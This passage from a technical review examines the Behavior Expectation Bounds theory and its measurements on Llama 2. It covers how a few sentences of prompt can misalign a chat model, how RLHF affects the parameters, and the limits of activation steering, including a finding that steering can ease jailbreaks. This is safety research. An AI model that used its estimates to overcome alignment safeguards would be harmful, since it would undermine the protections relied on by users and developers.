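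The guarantee can fail altogether when the summed divergence stays bounded and P− doesn't stay bad. Suppose P− opens with an insult and then continues with the same neutral multiplication table that P+ would write. If the insult is 50 times more likely under P− than under P+, a prompt containing it raises the weight of P− from one in 66 million to about one in 1.3 million. Adding more of the table to the prompt doesn't raise that weight further, and the next line is harmless whichever component it comes from.

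## Measurements on Llama 2 and the later work on steering

Nobody knows how to separate a trained model into P− and P+, so Wolf and colleagues used stand-ins in their experiments. They started from Llama 2 13B chat, a Meta model that had already gone through RLHF, and fine-tuned a copy on undesired statements from the collection by Perez and colleagues to serve as P−. They did this for two behaviors, labeled "agreeableness" and "anti-immigration" in the collection. Wolf and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned copy should resemble the true component if the original training data contained similar text. Whether it did is hard to check. The statements are short test items written by language models, and they may have little in common with training text such as a hostile forum thread.

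### Direct estimates of the parameters

For P+, Wolf and colleagues used the chat model unchanged, since it already behaved well. They generated prompts of various lengths with the bad stand-in, sampled 64 eight-token continuations from it, and averaged the log-ratio between the two models' probabilities. For agreeableness, averaged over ten prompts at each length, this divergence stayed between about 20 and 30. They took the lower value as β and the upper as β′, the upper limit in the theorems on prefixes and conversations. From 30 sampled texts, they estimated that the variance of the log-ratio grew by at most 50 per sentence, which makes σ about 7, or 0.35 times β. For anti-immigration, β was roughly half as large.

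A log-ratio of 20 multiplies the odds of P− by about 485 million, so by this estimate a single sentence is overwhelming evidence for P−. Whole sentences would give values at least as high, because tokens after the eighth cannot lower the divergence.

The value of β′ is less secure, because the theorem on prefixes requires an upper bound on the divergence for text drawn from P+, but the experiment measured it for text drawn from P−. The two divergences can differ a lot, as they did for the rude and the courteous writer in the first section. The same problem affects σ.

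In another test, Wolf and colleagues put a neutral passage and then one bad sentence before the sampled text. The divergence was lower during the neutral passage and returned to about 20 after the bad sentence. β-prompt-distinguishability requires this pattern for every opening, so one such passage is little evidence that the condition holds.

The chat model also kept behaving well when it read the stand-in's text, so it could be used as P+. But this also means that the chat model cannot contain this stand-in with any appreciable weight. At 20 per sentence, the chat model's log-probability for the stand-in's text would be 200 lower than the stand-in's own after ten sentences, which is possible under the mixture inequality only if α is below e⁻²⁰⁰.

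### The chat model's convergence to a bad stand-in

A second experiment tested whether the chat model comes to behave like its ill-behaved component as the prompt grows. This time the chat model represented the whole model P instead of P+. Wolf and colleagues also needed a new stand-in for P−, because text from the first one didn't misalign the chat model. They had trained both stand-ins on the same statements, so bad content alone doesn't explain why only the second one's text misaligned it.

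If each sentence of the prompt adds β to the log-odds of P−, the theory limits the divergence between P− and the whole model after n sentences:

D(P− ‖ P) < log(1 + e^(log(1/α) − βn)).

When α is small, the right-hand side starts near log(1/α), falls by β with each sentence, and levels off near zero after log(1/α)/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues fitted a straight line to the first three sentences of the measured curve for agreeableness and found that log(1/α)/β was about 3.

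The same ratio should mark the midpoint of the S-shaped fall in behavior expectation. For this test they scored a good answer as 1 and a bad one as 0, so the behavior expectation is the share of good answers. If P− always answers badly, the theory gives

share of good answers < 1 / (1 + e^(βn − log(1/α))).

Because the evidence adds up in the exponent, the share drops from 90% to 10% within only 4.4/β sentences.

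To measure the real curve, Wolf and colleagues generated ten prompts with the stand-in, drew 32 answers from the chat model after each sentence, and labeled each answer by hand as good or bad. After one sentence, all the answers were still good. The turning point came at about three sentences, close to the fitted ratio, and a protective prefix delayed it by about one sentence. The answers either showed the bad behavior or tried to avoid it, as one would expect from a mixture.

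The agreement on three sentences is a weaker test than it seems. Once the chat model's divergence from the stand-in is close to zero, it must answer almost as badly as the stand-in does. The same would be true of any model that adapts to its context, including the switching model described earlier, which has no persistent ill-behaved component. Adding good text after the misaligning prompt and checking whether the model recovers could distinguish a model with such a component from the switching model, but neither experiment did this.

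The two experiments also give different values of β. Wolf and colleagues put log(1/α) between 18 and 30 for the behaviors they studied, which means a prior weight between one in 66 million and one in 10 trillion. With a ratio of 3, β would be between 6 and 10, while the direct comparison gave 20. A β of 20 would put the turning point at 0.9 to 1.5 sentences, well before the observed one. The different stand-ins may explain the gap. Wolf and colleagues present the fitted values only as approximations and report β as a range from 5 to 20.

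The 320 answers at each length also came from only ten prompts, and the labels covered only the first sentence of each answer, so an answer that began badly and then corrected itself counted as bad. The experiment does show that a few sentences of the right text could misalign this chat model, but it gives much less support to the claim that the mixture is the reason.

### Does RLHF raise β?

To test their conjecture that RLHF lowers α but raises β, Wolf and colleagues repeated the convergence experiment on the untuned Llama 2 13B. For both behaviors, the fitted β was between 1 and 2, about a fifth of the value for the chat model. Some bad answers appeared after a single sentence, and their share then rose gradually, which fits a low β, since 4.4/β is almost three sentences for β = 1.5 and 0.6 for β = 7.5.

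This comparison doesn't settle the matter, because Wolf and colleagues changed the stand-in along with the model. They prepared P− for the pretrained model as they had for the direct estimates, but they had prepared it differently for the chat model's convergence. The fitting method also limits the slope. The divergence starts at no more than log(1/α), so it cannot fall by more than that. If P− had a weight of 0.1 in the pretrained model, the curve would start at 2.3 or lower, and the fitted slope could not exceed 2.3 per sentence even if the true β were 20. The gradual rise in bad answers suggests that β was low, but averaging over five prompts with different turning points would also smooth the curve.

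Evidence from a newer model supports only half of the conjecture. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) treats a prompt full of examples as evidence about which task the model should perform. If each example has probability p under the right task and q under the others, the paper's formula says that n examples multiply the odds of the right task by (p/q)^(Kn), where K measures how efficiently the model learns from each example. K log(p/q) therefore corresponds to β, but is measured per example instead of per sentence.

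Arora and colleagues fitted this formula to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, using three personality tests, a set of harmful requests and two reasoning tests. Tuning lowered the prior probability of the unsafe behaviors, but with enough examples their weight still rose to its maximum. They concluded that tuning changes the prior over tasks but not the model's knowledge of each task. If they are right, tuning lowers α and leaves β roughly unchanged.

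Their experiments on small models gave less clear-cut results. They trained networks on artificial text from five known sources and then tuned them toward one source. Direct preference optimization, a relative of RLHF that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, also changed the probabilities within each source. Heavier tuning with this method made every formula they tried fit worse.

Good fits also don't prove that models weigh evidence by Bayes' rule. Across seven tuned models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, the Bayesian formula had an average normalized error of 0.163, while three formulas without a Bayesian derivation had errors between 0.160 and 0.168. The Bayesian formula did best in one test on the small models, predicting the whole learning curve from its first 5% with an error of 0.049, against 0.062 for the next best formula. Arora and colleagues say they have not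 shown that language models are Bayesian learners.

No one appears to have published new estimates of BEB's α and β for models newer than Llama 2. Estimating them is hard partly because different mixtures can fit the same behavior about equally well. For this reason, *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), which models preferences as a mixture of several rankings, relies on prior assumptions to stabilize the fit.

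### How steering could guarantee alignment

BEB's theorems concern a model that only its prompt can influence. In their slides for ICML, Wolf and colleagues suggested that activation steering might remedy the weakness. They had already begun to study the drawbacks of steering in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024), first posted in January 2024 and revised in May 2025. They studied a model that adds a fixed vector to its internal activations at several layers, and presented the work at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025.

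Let r be the size of the added vectors. The theory rests on three assumptions about how steering changes the model's last internal vector, which determines the scores of the possible next tokens:

- The size of the change is λr, for some constant λ.
- The change raises the score of every good answer above that of every bad answer by at least Δ per unit of its length.
- On questions unrelated to the steered behavior, the change shifts the scores of the likeliest answers at random.

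Under the first two assumptions, steering multiplies the odds of a good answer over a bad one by at least e^(Δλr). With good answers scored +1 and bad ones −1, the behavior expectation is the hyperbolic tangent of half the log-odds. If B₀ is the score without steering, the steered score is therefore at least

tanh(Δλr/2 + arctanh(B₀)).

The paper states the theorem with Δλr, but its proof gives Δλr/2. The bound rises roughly linearly with r when B₀ is not too close to −1, and approaches +1 as r grows. A large enough vector therefore guarantees a score as close to +1 as one likes for any prompt that leaves some chance of a good answer.

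The required size depends on the prompt, however. The table gives the size that guarantees a score of +0.8 when Δλ = 1.

| Score without steering | Odds against a good answer | Vector size needed |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 9 to 1 | 4.4 |
| −0.98 | 99 to 1 | 6.8 |
| −0.998 | 999 to 1 | 9.1 |
| −0.9998 | 9,999 to 1 | 11.4 |

If a user makes good answers ten times less likely, the developer has to add another 2.3 to the vector's size. One fixed vector can work for every prompt only if no prompt pushes the unsteered score below some fixed value greater than −1. BEB puts an upper bound on the score of P− but no lower bound. The steering paper's formal guarantee mistakenly calculates the vector size from an upper bound γ on the unsteered score, when it needs a lower bound.

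The second assumption is the most demanding, since a single bad token on the wrong side of the line violates it. In an appendix, Wolf and colleagues allow some misclassified answers, as long as their total probability is small. The bound then holds, with a small loss, only up to a maximum r, beyond which steering may amplify the misclassified answers until they dominate. The guarantee therefore cannot cover arbitrarily hostile prompts when the vector is imperfect.

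### What steering costs

Wolf and colleagues measure helpfulness as the probability of the correct answer to an unrelated question. By the third assumption, steering raises the scores of some wrong answers relative to the correct one and lowers others. Because probabilities depend on the exponential of the scores, raising a score adds more weight to an answer than lowering it by the same amount removes. If two wrong answers are equally likely, and steering raises one score by x and lowers the other by x, their combined weight grows by a factor of about 1 + x²/2 for small x. The increase is about 0.5% for x = 0.1 and 2% for x = 0.2. For x = 1, the exact formula gives 54%.

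If P₀ is the probability of the correct answer without steering, their bound is

P(correct) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + k(1 − P₀)(1 + c²r²/2)],

where c measures the strength of the random shifts and k is at most one half. Small vectors therefore cost little, while the gain in alignment starts in proportion to r. A moderate vector can be a good bargain for this reason. For a prompt that has already pushed the score close to −1, though, the alignment curve is flat at first too, and the bargain is worse.

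The bound is also loose. At r = 0 it lies above the true helpfulness, and with k = 1/2 it does not imply any loss of helpfulness until r exceeds 1.4/c. It holds only with a probability that depends on the number of likely answers. For a question with four options, that probability is one half.

Wolf and colleagues steered Llama 2 13B toward refusing harmful requests and rejecting racist statements, and steered the chat version the opposite way. They derived the steering vectors from 128 pairs of contrasting texts and tested them on 100 requests and 100 statements. In every case, vectors of size r = 2.5 were enough to change the sign of the behavior expectation. They measured helpfulness with 100 questions each from multiple-choice exams in international law, medical genetics and high school computer science. The probability of the correct answer peaked near r = 0, had fallen only modestly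 at r = 2.5, and approached the chance level of one in four for large vectors. Performance on a coding test peaked in the same way, and results on Llama 3.1 8B were similar.

The curves have the predicted shapes, but the numbers agree less well with the theory. Fitting the alignment curves gave Δλ between 0.5 and 3, or between 1 and 6 with the slope from the proof. Directly measuring how far steering separates good from bad answers gave only 0.1 to 0.4. With Δλ = 0.3, the theorem guarantees only that a vector of size 2.5 raises a score of −0.8 to at least about −0.62, so it would not have predicted the observed change of sign.

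The linear rise on harmful requests has another explanation besides the hyperbolic tangent. The model always gave its most likely answer in that test, so each request flipped abruptly from one outcome to the other. Wolf and colleagues attribute the smooth average to requests flipping at different vector sizes. They tested steering on plain requests and statements, without the long misaligning prompts that BEB describes.

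Later work also challenges the assumption that steering's side effects are random. *Steering Externalities* reports that steering vectors built from harmless data can make a model easier to jailbreak, so the side effects may systematically weaken safety.

### When prompts and steering compete

Bigelow and colleagues, whose odds update for personas came up earlier, tested prompts and steering together. They modeled the log-odds of a persona as

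b + am + gN^(1−η),

where b is the prior log-odds, m the size of the steering vector, N the number of examples in the prompt, and a, g and η are fitted constants. On this account, steering changes the prior and examples supply evidence, and the two simply add. The exponent η discounts later examples, much as the relaxed condition in BEB's Appendix I does.

They tried 33 vector sizes, and the formula predicted how many examples a model would need before it adopted the persona at a given size. The predicted and observed numbers of examples correlated at 0.97 for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and at 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model they tested, adopted the personas after only a few examples.

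If steering and evidence add in this way, a fixed vector delays misalignment without preventing it. In BEB's terms, if a vector lowers the log-odds of P− by 12 and β = 6, the user needs two more sentences to misalign the model. But all the examples in these prompts favored the persona, so we can't tell from the data whether a model would recover slowly, as a true mixture would, once later examples count against the persona.

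The additive formula also holds only for moderate vectors. With very large ones, the models' yes-or-no answers drifted toward 50/50, even after long prompts. A vector that large can override the prompt, but it makes the answers close to random instead of reliably good.
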